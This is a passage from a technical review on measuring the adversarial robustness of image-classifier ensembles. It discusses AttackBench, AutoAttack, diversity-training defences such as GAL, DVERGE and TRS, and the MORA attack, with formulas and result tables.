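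Ordinary PGD can also estimate d(x) if the evaluator searches over ε for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts at 1/255, or one grey level, under the ℓ∞ norm. It doubles ε after each failure until the attack succeeds or, if the first attack succeeds, halves ε until it fails. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For an image with a true distance of 5.3 grey levels, a perfect attack would fail at 1, 2 and 4 and succeed at 8. The search would then try 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. These ten runs locate the distance to within a sixteenth of a grey level.

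This method's weakness is that its runs share one allowance of computation. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query, so each of the ten runs gets about 100 steps. PGD needed about 250 steps at a single perturbation budget before its results on the ADP ensemble levelled off, so this search would probably overestimate that ensemble's distances.

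They used this allowance to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine single classifiers. To score an attack, they first combined all the attacks by taking the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Let $A$ be the area under the attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the combined curve, $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, and $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images. Both areas run from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. The attack's optimality is

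$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*},$$

which is 1 if the attack always matched the best distance and 0 if it never succeeded within $\varepsilon_0$. On model A in the example above, an attack that overestimated every distance by 10% would score about 0.83.

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD with the search over ε scored 97.5% and its targeted version 97.6%, while the best norm-minimising attack scored 90.8%. An evaluator with a well-tuned fixed-budget attack can therefore get a good curve without switching to a different kind of attack.

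The choice of code can matter more than the choice of attack. Under the ℓ1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starts, five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the allotted computation before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets.

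### Adversarial Frontiers

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built on this work by asking how best to divide a fixed number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks. Their pool had seven attacks, three of which work under the ℓ∞ norm. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. Every attack also had runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes, and most had five random restarts.

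A greedy method determined the allocation. Starting with no queries, it repeatedly gives more to whichever run would raise average optimality most per added query. This produced attack suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, with each larger suite extending the one before it. The allocation was chosen using 17 models and tested on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model.

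The table gives the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query suite did at least as well as AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks.

| Norm | Whole curve | Reference budget only | Mean accuracy at the reference budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

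AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the ℓ∞ budgets that most papers on ensembles use, since it reduced accuracy further. It also needed fewer queries at those budgets, averaging between 192 and 6,691 per image depending on the model.

The whole-curve comparison is somewhat biased towards the new suites. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under the ℓ∞ norm, mean optimality on the held-out models was 99.6% for the new suite and about 99.2% for AutoAttack, and the straight lines could account for part of this small gap.

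Model rankings depend heavily on ε. When ranked by AutoAttack's results at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, one model led another by 71.1% to 58.9% at the reference budget of 0.5 but fell behind at larger budgets.

Some of the changes in ranking as the budget varies matter little in practice. At very small budgets, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. At very large ones, all the models have accuracy close to zero, so tiny differences can change the order. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of models was observed to reverse order beyond the reference budget.

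They propose ranking defences by the area under the curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the best defence on every image. This avoids choosing one ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget, including ones too large to be of interest. The two models in the ℓ2 example score almost the same, at 59.5% and 60.4%, and the model that trailed by 12 points at the reference budget has the higher score.

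These suites may need changes before they are used to test an ensemble. The attacks all rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. A voting ensemble would need a softened vote first. Scionis and colleagues also chose how to divide the queries without using any diversity-trained ensembles. Of the 12,000 queries in the largest ℓ∞ suite, 8,700 go to restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. In Bui and colleagues' tests of ensembles, targeted runs lowered accuracy by 10 points or more, so a suite tuned on ensembles would probably divide its queries differently.

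### The case for keeping fixed budgets

A fixed budget makes a claim of robustness testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a precise statement of what the attacker may do, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivial to refute. If a paper claims 50% accuracy at 8/255, anyone can attack the model at that budget and check whether accuracy falls below 50%. A claim that a model has a good curve of accuracy against perturbation size is much vaguer.

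Fixed budgets also suit the way researchers break defences. The attacks that lowered the ADP ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 0% took several rounds of tuning, all at ε = 0.01. Repeating that tuning at ten budgets would take a lot of work, and a curve measured with a weaker attack could be wrong at every budget.

The drawback of testing at a single budget is that designers can optimise for it. Risse and colleagues saw the curves of some models bend near the budget used in training, as if training had moved many images just past that distance and no further. A test at that budget alone would not show the bend.

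A reasonable compromise is to keep the conventional budget for comparisons and add a few others. An ensemble designed for ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 would also be tested at the conventional 8/255, at 4/255 and perhaps at 16/255, using the same attack with equal care at each budget. Even one extra budget is a useful check on a conclusion. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 throughout and repeated its main comparison at 8/255. The models trained for robustness at the larger budget were slightly less accurate on ordinary test images, but the overall pattern was the same.

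### The large-budget check

As ε grows, measured accuracy should fall to zero. At ε = 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so every image has an adversarial example unless the classifier always gives the same label. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be no higher than 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy above 10% at this ε, as one did with the error-correcting-code ensemble, is broken.

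Some attacks fail this check. Cinà and colleagues measured how often each implementation succeeded on CIFAR-10 with no limit on the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the Foolbox version of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 42.9% of images, and the worst version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on 86.2%. No model is robust to unlimited changes, so these failures must be due to the attacks or their code.

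Accuracy should also never rise as ε grows. If it does, the attack's search has failed at the larger budget on images where it succeeded at the smaller one. An evaluator can correct the curve by counting those successes at the larger budget too, but the uncorrected figures are worth checking first, because a rise means the search needs fixing.

Passing the check is weak evidence that an attack is good, because even a crude attack can succeed when the budget is large enough. An accuracy curve can also fall smoothly as the budget grows and still be badly wrong. The original evaluation of the ADP ensemble reported 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 30% at ε = 0.02, when the true accuracy at both budgets was zero.

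### Changing the step size with the budget

If an evaluator changes ε but not the step size, the attack's strength also changes. The table shows how this affects PGD with 20 steps of 2/255, a good setting for ε = 8/255.

| ε | Step size | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78ε | 15.7ε |
| 8/255 | 0.25ε | 5ε |
| 32/255 | 0.06ε | 1.25ε |
| 0.5 | 0.016ε | 0.31ε |

At ε = 0.01, the steps are so large that the attack may keep overshooting. At ε = 0.5, the attack can move each pixel value by only 40 grey levels, but turning a black or white pixel grey takes about 128. The large-budget check could then fail because the attack runs out of steps.

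The simplest remedy is to set the step size as a fraction of ε. With steps of ε/4, 20 steps can cover a total distance of 5ε at every budget. Yu and colleagues used ε/4 for PGD, and their own attack reduces its step size from 2ε to almost zero over the run. Auto-PGD's step size also scales with ε.

Scaling the step size with ε isn't always enough. At ε = 0.5, a step of ε/4 is 32 grey levels, and the gradient at the current image may be a poor guide that far away. According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size. With steps of 2/255, covering a total distance of 5ε would take 80 steps at ε = 32/255 and about 320 at ε = 0.5. Small budgets can also need many steps, as PGD on the ADP ensemble needed 250 at ε = 0.01. The evaluator should therefore test the effect of doubling the step count at the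 smallest, main and largest budgets.

Testing the budgets from smallest to largest saves computation. If an attack on an image succeeds at one budget, it also counts as a success at every larger budget, so only the remaining images need another run. For each of those, the final perturbed version from the previous budget is a useful starting point alongside the random ones.

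## When members pull the attack in different directions

If an ensemble averages its members' logits, the gradient of its margin is the average of the members' gradients. When those gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the average can be close to zero even if every member is easy to fool. Some forms of diversity training make this more likely, and testing with PGD can then badly overestimate the ensemble's robustness.

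### Training against aligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed the gradient alignment loss (GAL) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. They reasoned that if two members' losses rise in the same direction, an image that fools one will probably fool the other. For every pair of members, they measure the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Training minimises

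$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}J_m+\lambda\,\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a,\nabla_x J_b)\big),$$

where $J_m$ is member m's cross-entropy and λ, which they set to 0.5, controls how much diversity counts. The second term is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine, so it puts the most pressure on the pair whose gradients agree most.

To see what this does to an attack, suppose that all M gradients have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c. Their average then has length

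$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\,c}{M}} .$$

For three members, the average gradient has length 0.58 when the gradients are at right angles, 0.26 when c is −0.4, and zero when c is −0.5, the lowest value that all three pairs can share. For M members, the lowest value is −1/(M − 1), and the average gradient is always zero at that value. Adam and Speciel point out that in a large ensemble this ideal arrangement is almost the same as right angles, which independent training roughly produces. With eight members, the lowest shared cosine is only −0.14, but lowering the cosine from 0 to that value still shrinks the average gradient from 0.35 to zero.

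Real gradients also differ in length, and *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticises GAL for not balancing them. If two members' gradients are opposite and have lengths 3 and 1, their average points the same way as the longer one. Each step then lowers the first member's confidence in the correct class and raises the second's.

### A flat average with adversarial examples nearby

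A zero gradient at the original image guarantees nothing a few grey levels away. Suppose that only one pixel value matters, that the attacker may change it by up to 10 grey levels, and that t is the change. An ensemble averages the logits of two members with the margins

$$m_1=1-0.3\max(t,-2),\qquad m_2=1+0.3\min(t,2).$$

Each member loses confidence in one direction. In the other, its confidence rises briefly and then levels off.

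| t | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.6 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| −2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

BIM starts at t = 0, where the average has no slope, so it never moves. PGD succeeds if its random start lands more than 2 grey levels from t = 0, which happens four times in five. An attack on member 1 alone succeeds from the original image because it raises t to 10. This is one way that attacking a single member can work better than attacking the average, as Strauss and colleagues found.

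Real networks rarely produce a gradient of exactly zero, and PGD's sign step ignores the gradient's length. But once the large parts of the members' gradients cancel, the small parts that remain set the sign at each pixel. Those parts can change after every step, so the attack doesn't move in a consistent direction.

### DVERGE and the limits of low transfer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *DVERGE*, which does not penalise gradients directly. Take a photograph of a dog and one of a cat. The method alters the dog photograph, within a budget, until one of member i's hidden layers responds to it almost as it does to the cat:

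$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\ \|f_i^{\,l}(z)-f_i^{\,l}(x_{\text{cat}})\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_{\text{dog}}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $f_i^{\,l}$ is the output of layer l, and the method picks l at random for each pass through the training data. The altered photograph still looks like a dog but usually fools member i. The other members then train to label it "dog". The method repeats this for each member in turn, so every member learns to resist adversarial examples that fool the others but never trains on those made to fool it. In adversarial training, by contrast, a model has to learn to resist examples made to fool it.

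DVERGE greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members. Yang and colleagues attacked each member of several three-member CIFAR-10 ensembles with 50-step PGD at ε = 0.03. In the DVERGE ensemble, only 3 to 6% of the adversarial examples fooled another member. The rate was 60 to 70% for ADP and above 80% between two of the three GAL members.

Three-member DVERGE ensembles were only 2.2% accurate under a PGD attack on their combined prediction at the same budget. Low transfer between members doesn't rule out images that lower the confidence of all three.

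Yang and colleagues also tested how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The table shows the accuracy of five-member ensembles at ε = 0.03. In the first two rows, the attacker generated the altered images using other ensembles, and an image counted as correct only if the target classified all 30 altered versions correctly.

| Source of the adversarial images | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensembles | 33.3% | 55.0% |
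| Ensembles trained by the same method as the target | 9.2% | 26.7% |
| The target itself, with PGD | 0.5% | 5.2% |

Both methods help against an attacker without access to the model's parameters, since an ordinary five-member ensemble scored 0% in the first test. They were designed for this purpose. Kariyappa and Qureshi considered only such attackers, and Yang and colleagues wrote that white-box robustness was not their main focus. A white-box attack that breaks these ensembles therefore doesn't refute the original claims, but it is evidence against presenting the methods as white-box defences.

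Robustness to transferred attacks can improve while white-box robustness declines. For five-member DVERGE ensembles, increasing the budget for the altered training images from 0.05 to 0.07 raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 57.2% to 66.5%, but lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 48.9% to 42.3%. In the ensemble trained at 0.07, 79% of one member's adversarial examples fooled another member. Yang and colleagues suspect that such pairs caused the drop in white-box accuracy.

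### The case for smoothness

Two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still make nearly the same mistakes. *TRS* illustrates this with two jagged decision boundaries that lie almost on top of each other, although the small segments of one run at right angles to those of the other. Perpendicular gradients are informative only if they stay roughly perpendicular throughout the region the attacker can reach.

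The paper expresses this as a bound. Suppose that an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε always makes model F return a chosen wrong class. The probability that the same image makes model G return that class too, when both models were right on the original, is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ is a model's average loss on unaltered images and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model has for the target class on any input. B is the greatest length of the loss gradients, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. The constant β measures smoothness, since moving the image by a distance d changes each gradient by at most βd.

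The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the best alignment any single direction can have with both. If the gradients are identical (S = 1), the factor in brackets is 2, and if they are perpendicular (S = 0), it is about 1.71. Making identical gradients perpendicular therefore reduces this term by only 15%, the same as shortening both gradients by 15%. The last term, βε², allows for how much the gradients can turn as the image changes. If β is large, the bound is too loose to be informative, however different the gradients are at the original image.

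The theorem is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. Taken literally, $\ell_{\min}$ covers inputs that belong to the target class. A good model's loss on these inputs is close to zero, so a real classifier can hardly meet the condition on the denominator. The theorem also concerns two separate models rather than an ensemble, which can give the wrong label when only one of its members is wrong.

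The training method built on this theory, transferability reduced smooth (TRS), adds two penalties for each pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F,\nabla_x \ell_G)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}}\ell_F\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat{x}}\ell_G\|_2\big).$$

Because of the absolute value, the first penalty is lowest when the two members' gradients are at right angles, whereas GAL also rewards opposite gradients, which would mean the members contradict each other. The second penalty uses PGD to find a nearby image where the gradients are long, then shortens them there. This keeps the loss from changing quickly anywhere near the training image.

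The paper's CIFAR-10 results show what happens without that second penalty.

| Training penalty | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Similarity, plus gradient length at the training image | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Similarity, plus gradient length nearby (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% |

The ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients did best against FGSM and worst against PGD. Its 56.1% accuracy against FGSM does not reflect real robustness, because PGD fooled it on every image at half the perturbation budget used for FGSM. Its gradients at the original image were useless for one large step but good enough for 50 small ones. In the same test, PGD reduced the GAL ensemble's accuracy to 8.3% and the DVERGE ensemble's to 37.1%.

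Too much diversity can also make the ensemble worse at its task. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) bounds the expected loss under attack by the ensemble's own loss minus a measure of diversity. Raising diversity lowers the bound only if the ensemble's own loss doesn't rise by as much, and maximising diversity may make that loss rise by at least as much.

### How MORA weights the members

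MORA, Yu and colleagues' attack for ensembles, differs from PGD mainly in its loss, which reweights the members at every step.

Let $k_m$ be member m's margin in logits and $k_E$ the ensemble's margin in combined scores. A member's weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes with its own:

$$w_m=\frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}\ \text{ if } k_m>0,\qquad w_m=0\ \text{ if the member is already wrong}.$$

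If the ensemble averages logits, every member that is still right gets the same weight. If it averages probabilities, the weight is

$$w_m=\frac{s_2\,(1+s_1-s_2)}{M},$$

where $s_1$ is the member's probability for the true class and $s_2$ its probability for the runner-up. This is how fast the ensemble's margin shrinks as the member's logit for the runner-up rises. For voting, MORA calculates the weights in the same way from the softened vote.

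In an ensemble of three, a member that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1 has a weight of 0.1 × 1.8 / 3 = 0.06, while a member that gives them 0.55 and 0.45 has a weight of 0.45 × 1.1 / 3 = 0.165. The attack therefore weights the less certain member almost three times as heavily.

With only two classes, $s_2$ equals $1-s_1$ and the weight becomes $2s_1(1-s_1)/M$. This is proportional to the weight each member already has in the gradient of the averaged probabilities, so the formula alone changes nothing. The important difference is that fooled members are left out.

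In the earlier example with margins of 0.5, 8 and 8, the first member dominates plain PGD's gradient even after the attack has fooled it. MORA fools the easiest member first and then moves on to the next. In this example, the first member's weight drops to zero as soon as its margin does, and the other two then influence the attack direction equally.

As in the original EMPIR evaluation, though, dropping a fooled member may let it return to the right label. With averaged logits, it can also be worth pushing a fooled member further, since a very negative margin can outweigh several positive ones. MORA therefore keeps the ensemble's own scores in the loss:

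$$L=\mathrm{CE}\Big(\lambda\,N\big(\textstyle\sum_m w_m z_m\big)+(1-\lambda)\,N(z_E),\ y\Big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $z_m$ is member m's logit vector, and $z_E$ is the vector of the ensemble's combined scores. N divides a vector of scores by its margin, treated as a constant in the gradient, so that high confidence can't make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With λ = 0 the attack uses only the ensemble's scores, and with λ = 1 it uses only the weighted members.

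### Steps and momentum

At step i of I, MORA's step size is

$$\alpha_i=\varepsilon\big(1+\cos(i\pi/I)\big).$$

In a 100-step run, the step size starts at 2ε and falls to 1.71ε after 25 steps, ε after 50, 0.29ε after 75 and almost zero at the end. It stays above ε/4, a common step size for PGD, for more than three quarters of the run. The schedule is fixed in advance, unlike Auto-PGD's.

MORA uses momentum much as Auto-PGD does, except that it applies its sign steps to a separate running image and moves the image under attack towards the running one. Before each step, the attack checks the ensemble's real prediction and stops if that prediction is wrong.

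### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on the CIFAR-10 test set at ε = 0.01. They used four kinds of diversity training (ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS) and combined each set of members in all three ways. PGD took 100 steps of size ε/4 from each of five random starts. MORA took 100 steps at each of five values of λ between 0 and 1. Its multi-targeted version, with λ = 0.5, then took 100 steps toward each of the nine wrong classes for the images that were still classified correctly. MORA therefore took at most 1,400 steps per image, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack.

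The table shows robust accuracy for the eight-member GAL and DVERGE ensembles.

| Training | Combining rule | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA, multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | Averaging probabilities | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| GAL | Averaging logits | 53.7% | 30.9% | 30.7% |
| GAL | Voting | 49.6% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| DVERGE | Averaging probabilities | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| DVERGE | Averaging logits | 61.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
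| DVERGE | Voting | 53.7% | 50.0% | 46.1% |

The GAL ensemble seems about 6 points less robust than the DVERGE ensemble under PGD with averaged probabilities, but it is 28 points less robust under MORA.

Most of MORA's advantage over AutoAttack seems to come from getting a usable gradient through the combining rule. Averaging probabilities or voting can hide the gradients of confident members, while averaging logits doesn't. MORA beat AutoAttack by up to 10.0 points with averaged probabilities and 11.2 with voting, but by at most 0.8 points across the twelve ensembles that average logits. On the DVERGE ensemble with averaged logits, all three attacks agree to within about half a point.

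The rule doesn't account for PGD's failure on GAL, though. With averaged logits, PGD overestimated the accuracy of the GAL ensembles by 10, 15 and 23 points for three, five and eight members. For DVERGE and TRS, the difference was about one point or less at every size. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss didn't help on the eight-member GAL ensemble, where it left accuracy at 54.7%. One would expect this if GAL's opposed gradients send PGD in poor directions. TRS also pushes gradients apart, but it smooths the members as well, so their gradients should guide the attack better.

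MORA also needed far fewer steps. Yu and colleagues compared it with 500-step runs of four other gradient attacks, including PGD and two versions of Auto-PGD, on ensembles that average probabilities. MORA overtook all four after 7 steps on DVERGE with three members, 10 on DVERGE with eight and 31 on GAL with eight. A version without the member weights made faster progress at first but little after about 10 steps. This is the best evidence that the weights matter, since the two versions otherwise work the same way.

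A flat curve of accuracy against step count does not reveal this problem. Yang and colleagues ran PGD on a three-member DVERGE ensemble and concluded that the attack had converged, because accuracy fell only from 42.7% after 50 steps to 41.5% after 1,000. At the same budget, multi-targeted MORA reduced accuracy to 25.3% on the three-member DVERGE ensemble that Yu and colleagues tested.

The results for TRS need more caution because no trained models were available, and Yu and colleagues had to train their own with the official code. Their three-member ensemble classified only 70.0% of unaltered images correctly. Plain PGD reduced its accuracy to 14.0%, compared with 50.5% in the original paper, and MORA reduced it to 7.6%. Most of the difference from the published figure was there before MORA ran, so it comes from the trained models or the test settings, and MORA's results don't show how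 robust the original TRS ensembles were.

Results for GAL also vary widely between studies. Yang and colleagues found that eight-member GAL averaged 38.8% accuracy over three training runs under PGD at ε = 0.01, well below the 53.4% here. Yu and colleagues repeated each test five times and the results hardly changed, but repeating an attack on the same weights doesn't measure how much accuracy varies between training runs.

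### Failing while most members are right

GAL was designed on the assumption that an adversarial example has to fool several members of the ensemble. Yu and colleagues found that MORA could succeed while most members still classified the image correctly. With eight members, fooling three could be enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged logits.

A few badly fooled members can outweigh the rest, as in the earlier example with three members. Suppose there are two classes and six of the eight members are right with a margin of 1, while the other two are wrong with a margin of −4. The average margin is (6 − 8)/8 = −0.25, so averaging logits gives the wrong label. The six correct members each give the true class a probability of 0.73, and the other two each give it 0.02. The average probability is 0.55, so averaging probabilities still gives the right label. If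 a third member's margin also falls to −4, the average probability drops to 0.46 and the label is wrong, although five of the eight members are right.

The difference arises because a probability can't go below zero, whereas a logit has no lower limit. However badly the attack fools a member, that member can lower the average probability only by the amount it contributed.

In the table above, voting is the least robust rule for both kinds of training, even though it fails only when at least half of the members are wrong. A vote ignores confidence, so the attack only has to push each of those members just past its decision boundary.

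Counting the fooled members after an attack on the combined prediction shows whether the attack succeeded by fooling most members slightly or a few of them badly.

### Shared weaknesses and later methods

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure diversity by counting how many different altered images an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of separate models. On MNIST, the attacker needed more images for groups that also varied in architecture than for groups that varied only in their random starting weights. The researchers then trained 20 varied models further on labels from one teacher network. Fooling 85% of them then took substantially fewer images, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed.

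Nothing combined these models' predictions, so they were not ensembles, and the count can't substitute for robust accuracy. An attacker who needs four images to fool every model in a group might still need only one to make their average wrong. But the distillation result still matters for ensembles built from models with a common teacher, because testing the members one by one could miss a weakness they have come to share. Plain PGD would probably find that weakness easily, since members that share it are likely to pull the attack in the same direction.

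Later defences still use the older objectives. *Two is Better than One* (2025) applies ADP, GAL, DVERGE and a fourth diversity objective to ensembles of compact networks. The choice of objective seems to have mattered little for ResNet-18 members, changing each of the five accuracies it compares by less than two points. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes newer methods such as LAFED, which makes the members' internal representations less alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) mentions others that save training time by generating training images with faster but weaker attacks. It is especially important to evaluate ensembles trained this way with a strong attack.

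Some transfer attacks, which aim to fool a model the attacker can't see, also adjust each model's weight as they run. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) replaces plain averaging with weights based on how well the models' gradients agree and how sensitive each model is. MORA's weights depend on the ensemble's combining rule, which has no counterpart in the transfer setting, so using the newer attack on an ensemble would first require adding the combined prediction to its objective.

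## What attack suites add to plain PGD

PGD can fail on an ensemble because of a poorly chosen loss, a bad step size or a combining rule that hides the gradient. An attack suite runs several attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and counts the ensemble as robust on an image only if none of them succeeds. AutoAttack, the most widely used suite, gives a robust accuracy less than one percentage point below that of a careful PGD test on some models and more than 20 points below it on others.

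### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks. Croce and Hein fixed all of its settings in advance, so the user supplies only the model, the norm and the perturbation budget.

| Attack | What it searches for | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | the highest loss within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | a chosen wrong class within the budget | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
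| FAB, targeted | the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square | any wrong class within the budget, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

The first two are PGD with an automatic step size. The nine target classes are the wrong classes that score highest on the original image. For target t, the DLR loss becomes

$$L_{t}=\frac{s_t-s_y}{s_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(s_{(3)}+s_{(4)}\big)} .$$

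The untargeted version divides by $s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}$. If the targeted version did the same, any correctly classified image whose target class ranks third would have a loss of exactly −1 regardless of the scores, so the gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth scores in the denominator avoids this but requires at least four classes.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five random starts of the untargeted attack. The targeted runs lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was under two points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network (44.3% targeted, 46.0% untargeted) but more than 12 points on another network (35.9% targeted, 48.4% untargeted).

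FAB is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as linear and steps towards the nearest point on it. It succeeds if the smallest change it finds is no larger than ε. Square needs only the model's output scores. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake.

If attack k changes image i by $\delta_i^{(k)}$, the suite's robust accuracy is

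$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{k}\ \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta_i^{(k)})=y_i\big].$$

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The resulting accuracy can be lower than under the strongest attack alone, because the attacks don't all fail on the same images. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% under the individual attacks, and 29.4% under all four combined.

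An image that survives every attack requires 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 forward passes through the ensemble. With eight members, that is 15,200 forward-and-backward passes and 40,000 forward-only passes through single members. If 4,000 test images survive, they require about 61 million forward-and-backward passes and 160 million forward-only passes. The other images can need much less computation, because testing on an image can stop once one attack succeeds.

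Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from published papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. On the remaining model, the suite came within 0.03 points of a figure obtained with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, made AutoAttack the standard attack for comparing models. Before that, each paper usually reported results from its own attack and settings, so the figures were hard to compare. The leaderboard's main rankings use budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and anyone can download the listed models and attack them again.

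The standard AutoAttack code requires one vector of logits, so an ensemble's outputs have to be combined first. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the evaluator can pass in the logarithms of the averages. If it votes, the vote counts have no useful gradient, so the three attacks that use gradients can't work. Square also works poorly, because the count stays the same until a member changes its label and so gives the search no sign of whether a small change helped. The evaluator should run all four attacks on a softened vote and check the results separately against the real vote.

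### What a gradient-free attack can reveal

A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack such as Square, so the best white-box attack on a model is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If Square beats PGD, PGD has missed adversarial examples, usually because the gradients don't lead to them.

Square is normally clearly weaker than the best gradient attack. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, it left accuracy 7 to 10 points higher. The table shows two classifiers on which Square did much better than that.

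| Attack | Classifier with a discontinuous activation function | Classifier that resists cross-entropy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 93.5% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Square | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| AutoAttack | 18.5% | 0.0% |

The classifier with the discontinuous activation function keeps only the largest responses in each layer, so its output jumps as the image changes, and its gradients are a poor guide to which changes will fool it. FAB didn't fool it on any image. Square fooled it on more images than any gradient attack did. The classifier's published robust accuracy of 52.4% was almost three times too high.

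On the other classifier, Square was far from the strongest attack, but it would still have been a useful warning to an evaluator who had run only PGD with cross-entropy. With that loss, PGD barely lowered accuracy, leaving it at 89.5%. Square lowered it to 35.8%, which shows that the PGD result overestimated robustness. An attack with a different loss broke the classifier completely.

A small lead for Square is harder to interpret. It was the strongest attack on eight of the nine MNIST classifiers, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. On Mądry and colleagues' network, it reduced accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for both versions of Auto-PGD. That network's gradients are useful, but a run can get stuck, and AutoAttack doesn't restart Auto-PGD with the same loss and target. Mądry and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 89.3% using PGD with 20 starts, which closes most of the gap. Before concluding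 that an ensemble masks its gradients, an evaluator should check whether more restarts remove Square's advantage.

High accuracy under Square is weak evidence that a model is robust. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 71.4% accuracy under Square but only 0.3% under the full suite. Square uses random search, which is inefficient when an image has thousands of values, so it can miss weaknesses that a gradient attack finds within a few steps.

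### When PGD alone comes close

On adversarially trained single classifiers, PGD often gives nearly the same result as an attack suite. Doldo and colleagues ran long PGD attacks on 12 RobustBench models, and their results were within one percentage point of the leaderboard's figures for four of the five ImageNet models, within three points for all the CIFAR-10 models, and within seven for all the CIFAR-100 models.

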